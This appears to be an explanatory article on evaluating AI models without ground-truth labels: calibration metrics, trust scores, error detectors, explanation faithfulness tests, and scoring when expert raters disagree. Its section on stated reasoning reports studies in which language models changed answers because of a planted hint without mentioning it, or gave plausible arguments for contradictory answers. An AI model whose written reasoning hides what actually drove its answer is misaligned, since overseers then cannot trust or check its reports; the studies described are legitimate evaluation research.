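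The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used to compare image and text classifiers. The tester sorts n answers into M bins by confidence. If acc(Bₘ) is the share of correct answers in bin Bₘ, conf(Bₘ) the average confidence there and |Bₘ| the number of answers, then

ECE = (|B₁|/n) × |acc(B₁) − conf(B₁)| + … + (|Bₘ|/n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

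with the last term for the last of the M bins.

Suppose model A's answers on the 800 agreed photographs fall into two bins. On 600 photographs its average confidence is 98 percent and it is right 570 times (95 percent). On the other 200 its average confidence is 85 percent and it is right 150 times (75 percent). The gaps are 3 and 10 points, so

ECE = 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75 points.

For the 9,000 unlabelled photographs, the clinic can compute A's average confidence in each bin but not its accuracy, so it cannot compute the ECE.

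Guo and colleagues found that a small network from the 1990s was well calibrated on a set of photographs with 100 classes, while a much deeper and more accurate network was overconfident. One likely reason is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts all the confidences with a single number, which developers choose using labelled data. However, Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites evidence that some newer image networks are among the best calibrated.

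Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, many of them attempts to repair ECE. One weakness of ECE is that it depends on the size of the test set. If a perfectly calibrated model is 90 percent confident in every answer, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 3 points on 50 photographs and less than 1 point on 800. This makes it hard to use ECE to compare models tested on sets of different sizes.

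Errors can also cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also notes. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), a model gives half the items in a bin a probability of 0.35 and the other half 0.65, and half of all the items turn out positive. The average prediction and the observed share of positives are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero. The paper instead compares each prediction with 0.5 and reports an error of 0.15. That figure is correct if each half contains 50 percent positives. But if the 0.35 half contains 35 percent positives and the 0.65 half contains 65 percent, the model is perfectly calibrated. The tester has to check the labels in each half separately to tell these cases apart.

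### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can have an ECE of zero and still not help people decide which answers to check. In an eczema version of Lane's example, 60 percent of patients have the condition, and the model gives every patient a 60 percent probability of having it. The model is calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish patients who have eczema from those who don't.

ECE can even favour such a model over one that reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports them exactly almost never gives the same number twice. Without bins, each forecast is compared only with its own outcome, 0 or 1, so the error is always at least one third. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an error close to zero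 on a large sample. Wider bins reduce the problem, but Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error. If A reported its average confidence of 94.75 percent for every photograph, its ECE would still be 4.75 points, but the clinic could no longer see which answers were doubtful.

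Their alternative, averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the answers at a random confidence q. With rᵢ the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if not, it is the average over q of

(1/n²) × [(sum of rᵢ − yᵢ where rᵢ < q)² + (sum of rᵢ − yᵢ where rᵢ ≥ q)²].

Let pᵢ be the true probability that answer i is right. The expected score is the same expression with pᵢ in place of yᵢ, plus an added term, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by n². The added term does not depend on the model's confidences, and the rest is zero when the confidences equal the true probabilities, so reporting those probabilities gives the lowest possible expected score. But a constant forecast equal to the average of the pᵢ gives the same expected score. The new measure removes the reward for hiding information, but it does not reward a model for providing it, and it still needs the outcomes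 yᵢ.

The Brier score rewards useful differences in confidence. Suppose A were perfectly calibrated, with 95 percent confidence on the 600 photographs and 75 percent on the other 200. Its Brier score would be 0.0825, which is better than the 0.09 of an equally accurate model that was 90 percent confident in every answer. Because the score combines calibration, accuracy and informativeness, a difference between two models' scores could come from any of the three. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used it to score the confidence that 15 language models stated on 200 questions. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and several reasonably accurate models did worse than a calibrated random guesser.

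Lane describes a proposal by Tao and colleagues that avoids labels by redefining calibration. It compares a model's confidence with the share of slightly altered inputs on which the model gives the same answer. A model that is 80 percent confident should repeat its answer on 80 percent of the altered copies. This measures stability instead of correctness, so the constant classifier gets a perfect score if it is always 100 percent confident.

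### Confidence about unsolved problems

Testers can sometimes check a model's confidence even when nobody knew the answers in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each and then attempted them. Each forecast was about whether the model would find a proof or counterexample, so failing to find one counted as an outcome even though the conjecture stayed open.

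The researchers excluded eight problems that turned out to have been solved before the forecasts and five that they had not stated properly. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine:

| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

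The average forecast was 61.7 percent and the success rate was 10.3 percent, which gives an ECE of 51.3 points. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50 percent. Part of this overconfidence may come from how the problems were selected, because a conjecture was more likely to make the list if the model overestimated its chances.

The forecasts still contained some information about which problems the model would solve. In 71.4 percent of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved problem had the higher forecast, counting ties as half. This figure is the AUROC, and random forecasts would score 50 percent. With only nine successes, a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 52 to 91 percent. The result is even less certain because some of the problems had closely related proofs. A mathematician could reasonably use the forecasts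 to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model will solve.

The oracle was Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original conjecture. Khaitan and colleagues used language models to compare the two. The model had answered two of the excluded problems correctly as written, but the written versions lacked conditions that the original problems required. For some of the harder problems, the formal proofs also assumed geometric facts that Lean's library could not yet express.

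### The trust score

Other metrics have "trust" in their names. The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, rates a single prediction by comparing the input with labelled training examples. A program first groups these examples by label and may discard the most isolated ones in each group, since they could be errors. For an input x and a classifier h, the score is

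ξ(h, x) = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to the predicted class).

Suppose the nearest example to a new photograph is eczema, at distance 2, and the nearest example of any other condition is psoriasis, at distance 6. If the classifier answers "eczema", the score is 6/2 = 3. If it answers "psoriasis", the score is 2/6 ≈ 0.33, a warning that the answer may be wrong.

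The trust score requires labels for the training examples, though not for the new photograph. If dermatologists labelled a group of early melanomas as harmless moles, a classifier that repeats their mistake on a similar photograph will get a high trust score. The theoretical guarantee of Jiang and colleagues reflects this limit. Under certain assumptions, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the data, but even that classifier may often be wrong where classes overlap. One assumption is that an input much closer to one class than to another is more likely to belong to the closer class.

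That assumption depends on how the program measures distance. Two photographs of the same mole in different light can differ in almost every pixel, so the researchers also measured distances between the network's internal representations of the images. On five small datasets, the score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. On larger image datasets it helped little or not at all, and the result for a set with 100 classes was essentially negative. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines distances to training examples from every class with the classifier's own output, but it needs the training labels too.

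### NetTrustScore

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from the idea that people trust someone less for being confident when wrong or hesitant when right. If a model answers a question with confidence C, its question-answer trust is

Q = C^α if the answer is right,

Q = (1 − C)^β if the answer is wrong.

The exponents α and β control the reward for confidence in right answers and the penalty for confidence in wrong ones. The researchers set both to 1. They average Q over the questions for each possible answer z, which gives T(z), and then weight these averages by how common each answer is:

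NetTrustScore = sum over z of P(z) × T(z).

The first step requires labels, because the tester must know whether each answer is right before choosing a formula for Q. Wong and colleagues assume an oracle that provides every correct answer.

With both exponents at 1, the overall score reduces to

accuracy × (average confidence when right) + (error rate) × (1 − average confidence when wrong).

ResNet-50 classified 75.6 percent of 2,500 ImageNet photographs correctly, with an average confidence of 0.887 when right and 0.565 when wrong. Its trust score is therefore 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565), or about 0.78. MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, was right 68.7 percent of the time and scored 0.74. The researchers explain that the networks differ less in trust than in accuracy because ResNet-50 was more confident than MobileNet-V2 when wrong.

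But the score can reward the overconfidence it is meant to punish. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected Q is

pC + (1 − p)(1 − C) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)C.

This rises with C whenever p is above one half. A model that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.68 if it reports 80 percent confidence and 0.80 if it reports 100 percent. Wong and colleagues suggest raising β for medical uses, but with β = 2 the calibrated model scores only 0.65 and the overconfident one still scores 0.80. With both exponents at 1, NetTrustScore equals 1 minus the mean absolute error between confidence and correctness. Lane reports that an earlier review classed this measure as "bad" and advised against using it. A clinic that used this score to choose between A and B could end up with the more overconfident model.

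### Warnings during deployment

A tool that runs alongside a model can learn from labelled data in advance and then flag doubtful predictions when no labels are available. The replication study by Pinconschi and colleagues examined three such tools:

- SelfChecker estimates what each layer of a network usually produces for each class. It raises an alarm if most of the layers it consults point to a different class from the network's final answer.
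- DeepInfer works backwards through the network's calculations to find conditions that the input should meet, then uses validation data to set how many violations to allow.
- Prophecy learns rules that separate right from wrong predictions by the activity inside the network. Nobody had used it for this purpose before.

SelfChecker's published results could be reproduced, with minor differences, on the one model its developers supplied, which classifies small photographs. SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of the model's 1,955 mistakes (64 percent) and 239 of its 8,045 correct answers (3 percent). The model's accuracy was 80.5 percent overall and 91.7 percent on the unflagged answers, which still included 704 mistakes.

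Researchers reproduced DeepInfer's published results for eight models that predicted diabetes or house prices, but not for the other 21, which concerned bank customers and credit. Some scripts omitted part of the code, and others read precomputed values. The researchers could not reliably reproduce any of a second set of DeepInfer's results, partly because two models had been swapped between folders.

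The tools' scores were also hard to compare because "positive" did not always mean the same thing. SelfChecker's developers count a wrong prediction as positive, while the usual convention is to count a correct one. This choice changes the F1 score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive verdicts that are right. SelfChecker raises the same alarms either way, but its F1 score is 72.6 percent if wrong predictions are positive and 94.3 percent if correct ones are.

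Pinconschi and colleagues therefore compared the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which does not change when the two categories swap names. With TP and TN for the positives and negatives that a tool identifies correctly, and FP and FN for those it gets wrong, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The score is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones. After the researchers adapted DeepInfer to images and SelfChecker to tables, DeepInfer averaged 0.41 on tables, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On the photographs, SelfChecker scored 0.68, DeepInfer about 0.62 and Prophecy 0.06. Prophecy scored 0.50 on them when it learned from a balanced set of right and wrong predictions.

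Even this ranking is doubtful, because the published counts are inconsistent about how often the models were wrong. One model of bank customers made 202 mistakes in 1,058 predictions. For each tool, the mistakes it caught and the mistakes it missed should add up to 202, but they add up to 538 for SelfChecker, 648 for DeepInfer and 232 for Prophecy. At least some of the coefficients must therefore measure something other than the detection of mistakes. Scores calculated with the same formula are comparable only if they are also based on the same list of right and wrong predictions.

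### Testing an explanation by removing pixels

The clinic may also want to know why A called a mole harmless. Many explanation methods score each pixel's importance and display the scores as a heat map. A faithful map should highlight whatever the model relied on, even if it is medically irrelevant, such as a ruler at the edge of the photograph. A dermatologist therefore can't judge whether the map is faithful by checking whether the highlighted areas are medically relevant.

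Deletion tests check whether the map reflects the model's actual reasons by removing the pixels that the map ranks highest. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes them step by step and plots the model's confidence in its original answer. A steep fall suggests that the map found pixels the model relied on, and the test requires no correct diagnosis. However, a photograph full of grey holes resembles nothing in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

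Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to deal with this. They remove the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, train a new network on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy drops. Retraining makes a large difference. When they removed 90 percent of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs, a retrained network still reached 63.5 percent accuracy, compared with 76.7 percent on complete images. Several popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

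ROAR, however, tests a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. If A recognises melanoma only by its colour, although the shape of the border would do equally well, a network retrained without the colour can learn to use the border and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then rate a perfectly faithful map of A's reasons as worthless. It could also make the opposite error and rate an unfaithful map highly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, point out that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class to the retrained network. ROAR also needs labels to retrain the network and measure its accuracy.

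### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. An explanation of a trained network should change when its training is erased. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the higher layers became random. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any training.

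The check needs no labels and can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it proves little. A program that draws random dots passes, since each new map differs from the last. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) show that uninformative maps can score well for similar reasons. They also argue that a map may legitimately stay similar, because randomising the top layers leaves much of the activity in the lower layers intact.

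### When explanations disagree

If two faithful explanations had to match, testers could look for disagreement between methods, as they do with models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. One of their measures is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

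If two explanation methods each list the five most important facts about a loan applicant and the lists share two, their feature agreement is 0.4. The researchers found that explanation methods often disagreed, and that the practitioners they studied had no principled way to choose between them.

But two explanations, unlike two diagnoses, can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model computes 2a + b for an applicant with a = 0.1 and b = 5. A method that ranks features by how much the result would change if each rose by one unit puts a first. A method that ranks them by how much each contributed to the result puts b first, because b added 5 and a only 0.2. Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions. A clinic has to decide which question it wants answered before it can score an explanation.

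### MetaQuantus

Metrics for explanations also give conflicting results, and there is no ground truth to show which are right. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, which tests the metrics themselves by making minor and disruptive changes to the input or the model. A metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should both stay about the same after a minor change and shift after a disruptive one. Each of these four requirements is scored from 0 to 1, and the metric's overall score is their average.

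The second kind of change, the disruptive kind, is meant to catch a metric that gives every explanation the same score. A metric can still pass both tests while measuring the wrong thing. Suppose it rewards heat maps for highlighting the centre of the photograph. Slight noise would barely move the highlighted area, while a disruptive change might scatter it, so the metric could pass without measuring faithfulness. MetaQuantus also relies on the tester to judge which changes are minor and which are disruptive.

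### Stated reasoning in language models

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out whether this text reflects what determined the answer, a tester can plant a cause. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. They then looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted option and counted how often its reasoning mentioned the hint:

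faithfulness = (switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint) / (switches to the hinted option).

The average was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. The researchers corrected for the fact that some models change their answer by chance when they answer a question twice. The test requires a cause that the tester controls, but it doesn't require correct answers, since the hint can point to a right or a wrong option.

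In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. A model that systematically answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably justifying an answer it reached for some other reason. They found this pattern in 13 percent of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

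The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they have different denominators. Chen and colleagues' 25 percent is a share of only the cases in which a hint changed the answer, while the 0.04 percent is a share of all question pairs, most of which may not have involved such a bias. The second test also misses any hidden influence that leaves the two answers consistent. Neither percentage is an overall rate of honest reasoning, and both come from models that their developers have since replaced.

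Written reasoning seems more informative about hard steps than about simple biases. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that when models had to work through a difficult clue to use it, their written reasoning almost always showed that they had done so. A model can follow a remark about a professor without writing out its reasoning, but it may be unable to solve a long calculation that way.

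A model's reasoning is incomplete if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer, but reasoning that mentions the hint may still omit other causes that the tester did not plant. A clinic using a language model could add a referring doctor's guess to some of its cases and read the reasoning whenever the diagnosis changed to match. If the model mentioned the guess in all of 30 such cases, the clinic could be 95 percent confident that the model leaves out this kind of influence less than about 10 percent of the time. The test would not show whether the model also relies on the ruler.

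## How is a model scored when qualified people disagree about the answer?

So far the clinic has compared the accuracy of A and B only on the 800 photographs on which its dermatologists agreed. To use the other 200, it has to decide what counts as a right answer when the dermatologists name different conditions. It could use the most common diagnosis, the whole spread of diagnoses, the opinion of a particular group, or a list of acceptable diagnoses. Which model scores higher can depend on this choice. Before choosing, the clinic should find out how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes.

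### Label errors

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that looked doubtful based on a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a random sample of those flagged in the largest sets, and chose the original label, the program's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. By this standard, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15 percent in MNIST to about 10 percent in QuickDraw, a collection of hurried drawings.

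Not all of these labels are mistakes, however. In ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 labels for different reasons:

| Workers' verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| A majority chose the program's suggestion | 1,428 |
| A majority chose both labels | 597 |
| A majority chose neither label | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

Only 1,428 of the images have an agreed replacement label. A photograph of a computer on a desk can have two correct labels. The 598 images without a majority may be disputed rather than mislabelled.

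Removing the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on just the 1,428 images with corrected labels, NASNet fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce systematic labelling errors. The way they found the errors may also have contributed, because their program used ResNet-50's predictions. Every corrected label is therefore one that ResNet-50 had favoured, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second.

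### Repeat ratings and adjudication

Asking many more people can show whether a doubtful label is a mistake. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 ratings for each of 4,645 items. In most of the items, people read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers chose 3,113 of these items because only three of the five original raters had agreed on the label.

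One text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither", so the old label was probably a mistake. Another text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The original raters also split three to two on this one, but the new raters split 50 to 50, which confirmed that the label was disputed.

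The new majority differed from the old one for 25 percent of the chosen items in one source dataset and 32 percent in the other. Such changes are likely with small panels. If 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers, a random panel of five has a 32 percent chance of favoring the other, while a panel of 100 has about a 2 percent chance.

Asking the same people twice helps separate careless answers from settled opinions. Suppose all raters hold the same view but give the wrong answer by accident 40 percent of the time. They would split 60 to 40, but each would change their answer on 48 percent of repeats (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If raters rarely change their answers, carelessness cannot explain the split. A rater who has misunderstood the instructions would also answer consistently, so the clinic should ask for reasons too.

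In adjudication, raters who disagree discuss the item and try to settle on one answer. Northcutt and colleagues, for example, had at least two experts review each of 1,934 ImageNet images. The experts agreed on 77 percent and reached a consensus on all the rest after reviewing them together. Discussion helps when one expert has noticed something the others missed. But experts who have to agree on a single choice will produce one even if the photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A clinic that uses adjudication should therefore keep the original diagnoses and let its dermatologists leave a case unresolved.

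### What each scoring rule treats as correct

Once the clinic has corrected the mistakes it can find, it still has to score the models on the disputed photographs. Each rule discards something:

| Scoring rule | What counts as correct | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most common answer | The judgement of everyone in the minority |
| Full distribution | The share of raters who chose each answer | Differences in skill and care, since all raters count equally |
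| Agreement with a stated group | The answers of that group | The judgement of everyone outside the group |
| Set of acceptable answers | Any answer that enough raters accept | Answers below the cut-off, and preferences among those above it |

Scoring against the full distribution takes many ratings per image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) presents CIFAR-10H, a collection of 511,400 ratings of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 51 per image. With 51 raters, a measured share of 60 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With the clinic's three dermatologists, the standard error would be 28 points, too large to score a model on a single photograph.

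Peterson and colleagues compared networks with the ratings using log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to an answer that people chose. If h(c) is the share of raters who chose answer c, and p(c) is the probability that the model gave it, then

log loss = −(sum over answers c of h(c) × log p(c)).

To score against the majority label instead, the tester sets h to 1 for the most common answer and to 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

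Suppose 60 percent of raters call a photograph "eczema" and 40 percent call it "psoriasis". A gives eczema a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.6, with the remainder on psoriasis in both cases. Against the majority label, the losses are

A: −log 0.99 = 0.01,

B: −log 0.6 = 0.51.

Against the distribution of ratings, they are

A: −0.6 × log 0.99 − 0.4 × log 0.01 = 1.85,

B: −0.6 × log 0.6 − 0.4 × log 0.4 = 0.67.

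The ranking reverses although neither model has changed. A scores badly against the distribution of raters' answers because it gave only 1 percent probability to the answer that 40 percent of raters chose. With these probabilities, A has the lower loss only if more than 88 percent of raters choose eczema. Both models have the same accuracy because both name eczema as the most likely condition, and a rule that accepts either diagnosis would also score them equally.

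Nie and colleagues found a similar reversal among real models. On the items from one source, DistilBERT matched the majority label least often of nine models (51 percent, compared with 64 percent for the best), but it had the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of ratings, at 0.67. This divergence is the log loss minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve. Giving all three answers equal probability produced a divergence of only 0.36, lower than that of any of the nine models. DistilBERT may therefore have scored best because its predictions were uncertain on every item, rather than because it predicted where people disagree.

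A model's agreement with a particular group is easier to interpret if we know how well the group's members agree with one another. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) recommends judging programs that trace the outline of a lesion by whether they agree with experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another. Dolphin and Knowles made a similar comparison by leaving out one of three dermatologists at a time, but they had to exclude most of their data. Of the 716 available cases, 318 had images that all three dermatologists found good enough to assess, and the researchers could reconstruct who had given which diagnosis in only 78 of those.

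The choice of raters can also change the score. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that people in different regions rated skin tone significantly differently, even though the ratings were highly reliable by the usual statistical measure. A model may therefore match raters in one region better than those in another.

### Several possible diagnoses

Dermatologists often give a list of possible conditions instead of a single diagnosis. In the dataset that Stutz and colleagues studied, several dermatologists each ranked the conditions they considered possible from a set of 419. The usual scoring method gives a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, adds up the points and keeps only the condition with the highest total as the label.

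In one case with six dermatologists, melanoma appeared on five lists and haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, on four. If tied conditions receive full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33, so the label omits melanoma. A classifier whose three most likely conditions included haemangioma but not melanoma would therefore count as correct.

Stutz and colleagues instead treat the lists as evidence about an unknown set of probabilities for the conditions. They draw 1,000 sets that are plausible given the lists and find the most likely condition in each. A label's certainty is the share of draws in which that condition is the most likely. A classifier's score on a case is the share of draws in which the most likely condition is among the classifier's top three answers. Under one of their two statistical models, the classifier that left out melanoma scored 0.70 on this case,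 and a classifier that included both conditions scored 1.

The certainty of the leading condition was well below 1 in at least a quarter of the cases. Accuracy over the whole test set varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. That range is as large as the gap between A and B on the agreed photographs, although some of the variation would cancel out if the clinic scored both models against the same draws. The ranking of the classifiers also changed when they had to match the two or three leading conditions instead of only the first.

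The method has a setting for how far to trust the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. With complete trust, the uncertainty disappears and the score becomes ordinary accuracy. Collecting more opinions would also make the leading condition more certain, but the case might still be unclear, because a thousand dermatologists could establish that only 55 percent of the profession favours haemangioma.

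### Calibration when raters disagree

Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, gives misleading results when the label is a majority vote. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on every photograph, and models A and B both always choose the majority answer, A with 99 percent confidence and B with 60 percent. Both are 100 percent accurate against the majority label, so A has a calibration error of 1 point and B has an error of 40 points, even though B's confidence matches the share of raters who chose that answer. To reach zero with the same answers, B would have to assign them 100 percent, despite the experts' disagreement on every photograph.

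Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated this with part of ChaosNLI. They constructed an imaginary classifier that reproduced the 100 raters' shares exactly. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a real language model. They propose comparing the model with the raters on each item:

distance = ½ × (sum over answers c of |p(c) − h(c)|).

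For the photograph with a 60 to 40 split, the distance is 0.39 for A and 0 for B. The two measures can also differ on whether a model has improved. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the model's average distance from the raters only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large distances, but the model also matched the raters almost perfectly on fewer items.

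The imaginary classifier always matched the majority label, so its error of 0.25 means that the majority answer received 75 percent of the ratings on average. The classifier would score 100 percent against the majority label but agree with a randomly chosen rater only 75 percent of the time. For the same reason, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues that even an expert can almost never score highly unless the ground truth is fairly certain.

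In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to include disagreement in performance metrics. Stutz and colleagues point out that it works only for tasks with two classes and one answer per rater, so it could not handle ranked lists of 419 conditions.

### Judges and several defensible ratings

Developers who use a language model as a judge usually check it against human ratings, but the raters may disagree with each other. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this disagreement to how developers ask the question. A rater who thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable descriptions of a comment usually has to pick one.

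Suppose that 35 of 100 raters accept only "toxic", 45 accept only "not toxic" and 20 accept both. If those 20 pick "toxic" when forced to choose, "toxic" wins 55 to 45. If they pick "not toxic", "not toxic" wins 65 to 35. The majority label changes even though no rater's opinion does. A judge that also accepts both answers would be marked wrong if it picked the minority label.

Guerdan and colleagues express this as

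observed choices = F × (E × θ),

where θ is a list of the shares of raters who would accept each set of answers after careful thought. The matrix E describes how often raters make mistakes about which answers they accept, and F describes how they choose when they have to pick one. An evaluator who knows only the observed choices cannot recover θ without making assumptions about E and F. Asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable removes the need for F. In the example, the developer would learn that 55 raters accept "toxic" and 65 accept "not toxic", and could then decide how many must accept "toxic" before the system hides a comment.

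The researchers compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one their own method selected. They measured performance on one dataset, by the standard they propose. They also assume that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and choose between acceptable answers in the same way. But the basic problem does not depend on these assumptions, and it also affects attempts to correct a judge's average score with a small sample of human ratings.

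### Poor instructions and unequal expertise

One objection is that clearer instructions and better raters would remove much of this disagreement. Stutz and colleagues agree that unclear instructions can make people disagree about easy cases. Nie and colleagues took care to exclude careless raters. For the items about texts and statements, about 40 percent of applicants failed a test of five easy examples. The researchers also mixed items with a nearly unanimous answer into the real work and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75 percent of them right.

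Many items still divided the remaining raters. A separate panel rated 200 items from each dataset, and its distribution of answers differed from the first panel's by an average distance of only 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. No model came closer than 0.2. The disagreement is therefore reproducible. Random carelessness would not explain this so well on items where most people can see the answer, but vague instructions can also produce a reproducible split. The parachute example may depend on how strictly people interpret "definitely correct", and raters who felt uncertain were told to choose the best category anyway.

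Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the least certain skin condition cases with two dermatologists. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and little of it to mistakes. This was an informal exercise with only two people, but it suggests that better raters would not have resolved most of those cases.

When some raters are more expert than others, there is good reason to give their votes more weight. Dawid and Skene's method gives more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates, and *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in image datasets, estimates each rater's ability together with each image's difficulty. Weighting can change the labels considerably. In *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of sound recordings, weighting produced more labels than a majority vote in every category, because a few reliable raters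 could outweigh the rest.

However, these methods usually judge raters by comparing them with one another, a limitation that *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) also points out. A specialist who alone recognises a rare disease could receive a low weight for disagreeing with everyone else. The clinic can avoid this by testing its dermatologists on photographs that have biopsy results. The objection, even if correct, does not justify using the majority label, because a majority of confused or inexperienced raters can also be wrong.

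### Facts and values

Dermatologists who disagree about a mole are disagreeing about a fact, which a biopsy can often settle. Their votes are evidence, but the share of votes for a diagnosis is not the probability that it is correct. If 100 raters were each right 60 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a 60 to 40 split would give odds of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, in favour of the majority. A model's confidence of 99 percent in the majority diagnosis would then be reasonable. If the same misleading feature had influenced most of the raters, the majority might be no better than a guess.

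Experts sometimes make the same mistakes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* measured agreement by kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. The dermatologists' agreement with the label was 0.61 on ordinary images but only 0.08 on difficult ones, where their agreement with one another was still 0.275. Histology had confirmed nearly all the labels whose source the researchers could trace, so the experts' opinions were weak evidence about the difficult images.

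The clinic can therefore use biopsies to choose between A and B for disputed moles. Biopsying a random sample of moles on which dermatologists split 60 to 40 would show how often the majority is right. If A gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.6, A has the lower expected loss when the majority is right more than 88 percent of the time, and B has the lower expected loss otherwise.

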